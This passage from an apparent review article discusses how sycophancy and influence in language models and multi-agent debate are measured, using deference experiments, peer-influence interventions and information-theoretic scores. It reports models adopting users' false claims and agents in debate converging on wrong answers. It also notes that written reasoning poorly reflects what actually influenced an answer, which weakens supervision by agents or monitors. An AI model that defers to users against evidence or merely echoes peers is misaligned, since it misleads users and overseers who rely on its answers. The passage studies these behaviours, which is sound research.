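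The prompts read more like ordinary requests than SWAY's do, but the comparison is less controlled. SWAY's paired prompts differ only in the direction of the nudge, whereas a sceptical and a credulous prompt about social media may also differ in tone or detail, or ask slightly different things. The scores also depend on which model writes the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts by Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of models hardly changed, so the scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how far any one model defers.

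### Resisting users and resisting evidence

A model can score well on all three measures by never changing its answers. Bhalla and Gligorić acknowledge this, as do Botas and colleagues, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests how much it matters. In its experiments, four recent models answered multiple-choice questions after a prompt attributed an answer to the user or to another source. The models followed wrong claims from users more often than the same claims from a neutral third party, as in BASIL. But they followed apparently credible sources much more often than users, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

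Models that were more resistant to users were also more resistant to good evidence. The table shows how often two of the models adopted an answer that conflicted with their own. Half of the suggested answers were correct, and the reliable sources included experts, textbooks and tool results.

| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
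| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 gave in to users far less often than Sonnet 5, so a developer who tested only the user's suggestions would prefer it. But Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from reliable sources, and Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of source. If the sources are equally common, knowing which one made a suggestion gives 0.079 bits of information about whether Sonnet 5 will adopt it, compared with 0.004 bits for Opus 5. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

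The same experiments tested whether models were trying to please the user. Some prompts said that the user would see the answer, while others said that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount either way. This suggests that the models treated the user's claim as stronger evidence than it was, although a habit that began with pleasing raters might persist even when no rater will see the answer.

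### What an agent takes from its peers

Developers also have AI agents check or debate one another's answers, and may take agreement as confirmation. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this agreement comes from the agents influencing each other. Three copies of a model answered a question separately, then read one another's responses and answered again over several rounds. Because an agent may change its answer simply by thinking again, the study included a control condition in which the agents had the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses.

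Batra and colleagues then changed what an agent read and measured the change in ln[p(Y)/p(X)], where X was the agent's previous answer and Y was a disagreeing peer's answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, showing only the peer's answer raised this value by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of Y over X by 1.8. Showing only the peer's reasoning raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7.

The stated source of a message affected whether models adopted its answer, even when the text stayed the same. Labelling a peer's response as the agent's own previous response raised the log odds of adopting its answer by 0.75 to 1.30 in the three models tested. Describing the peer as having a strong record instead of a poor one raised them by 0.56 to 1.91, while calling it a professor instead of a member of the public raised them by only 0.01 to 0.79. These models gave more weight to a peer's record than to its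 title, which is roughly what a rational reader should do. The users in Wang and colleagues' study had stated only their level of expertise, not their record.

In another intervention, Batra and colleagues blocked the attention connections that let the agent read its peers' messages. This removed all the measured influence in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% in Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen also carries information from earlier text in a running memory that the block doesn't reach, so an auditor who examined only attention would underestimate the influence.

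These experiments all show influence, because Batra and colleagues changed the message, its label or the agent's access to it and observed the effect on the agent's answer. They also found that the agent's written reasoning may be a poor guide to this influence. When agents had to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, 65.4% of Qwen's changed answers were already in place before it wrote any reasoning of its own, compared with 22.3% in the control condition.

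The influence made agreement less informative. Batra and colleagues summarise this as the number of independent voters to which three agents are equivalent:

n = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one agent answers a question correctly and whether another does. The value of n is 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, n was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition.

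Three rounds of debate made the majority answer about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote in two of the models, with no clear gain in the third. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control condition. If a supervising agent discusses an answer with the agent that produced it, the supervisor's approval may therefore add little independent evidence. The three models had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and all the agents in a debate were copies of one model, so different models might stay more independent.

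### Predicting a reply

Someone who has only a transcript can't change the messages and rerun the conversation. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, estimate transfer entropy from transcripts instead. They use a language model to predict one speaker's words, with and without access to what another speaker said before:

STE(Y → X) = average of [log₂ p(X | all earlier text) − log₂ p(X | earlier text without Y)]

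They call this semantic transfer entropy and report it in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one. If a word has probability 0.5 with the other speaker's messages and 0.125 without them, it contributes 2 bits.

In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, information flow averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. Goodall and colleagues also compared therapy sessions that experts had rated as good or poor. The flow from therapist to client averaged 0.76 bits per token in the good sessions and 1.62 in the poor ones, where therapists tended to direct the conversation instead of following the client.

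These figures show prediction, so Goodall and colleagues describe the measure as directed predictive dependence. They hide a speaker's messages by blocking attention connections, much as Batra and colleagues do. Batra and colleagues block the connections inside the agent whose answer they are measuring, which changes what that agent can use. Goodall and colleagues block them inside a separate model that forecasts what a person said. This changes the forecast, but the person still read every message.

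A high value may therefore reflect a shared topic or an ordinary question and answer. If a persuader asks whether the listener has heard of a charity, the question makes the reply much easier to predict, whether or not the listener's opinion changes. A low value doesn't mean that persuasion failed. The measured flow was lower when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues warn against concluding that stories are ineffective. An analyst studying an overseer and a model could use the measure to choose which of their conversations to rerun with altered messages.

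### Coordination without messages

Agents in a group can also depend on one another in ways that examining them in pairs would miss. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

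The analysis looked for synergy over time. One test compares how well the group's error V predicts its own next value with how well the separate guesses X₁, …, X₁₀ predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V next)

If the current error gives 1 bit about the next one and no single guess gives any, Ψ is 1 bit, and the predictive information exists only in the combination of guesses. If all ten agents make the same guess and each guess gives that same bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Ψ can therefore be negative even when there is synergy, if there is also a lot of redundancy.

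Each group received one of three randomly assigned treatments: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, or a prompt to think about what the other agents might do. The synergy tests were positive overall, but the guesses of three agents at a time reliably predicted what followed only under the third treatment. Groups did better only when their agents combined different roles with a shared direction.

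Because assignment was random, the experiment shows that the prompts influenced how the groups coordinated. The synergy scores show only prediction. The agents could affect one another only through the "too high" or "too low" message, and they all responded to it at once, so a positive score can't identify which agent influenced which. For a panel of supervising agents, the score could show that the panel behaves as more than a set of separate judges, but the developer would still need to change one agent's input to find out how much the others depend on that agent.

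### How far a system moves people

Researchers can measure an AI system's influence on people by randomly assigning them to talk with it or to a control condition, then comparing their views. They usually report an effect size, such as a rise in support for a policy from 50% to 60%. If the two groups are equally large, this rise corresponds to only 0.007 bits of mutual information between the assignment and a person's view. If the system instead argues for the policy with half of the people and against it with the rest, and support ends at 60% and 40%, the mutual information is 0.029 bits.

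Measuring both directions of influence in bits makes them comparable. When a user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, GLM-5.2's expressed belief might rise from 40% to 60%, as in the earlier example. Treating the model's expressed belief as its chance of answering yes gives the same 0.029 bits. A system that moved people this much would influence its users about as much as they influenced it.

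Mutual information can also detect changes that leave the average the same. Bhalla and Gligorić cite evidence that sycophantic models make users more confident in their existing views without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose opinions run from 1 to 5 and everyone in the control group is at 2 or 4, in equal numbers. If talking to the system moves half of the people at 2 to 1 and half of those at 4 to 5, the average opinion stays at 3, so the average effect is zero, but the mutual information between group assignment and opinion is 0.311 bits.

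For a simple change in support, the effect size is more useful than a measure in bits because it shows the direction of the change. A fall from 50% to 40% and a rise from 50% to 60% both give 0.007 bits.
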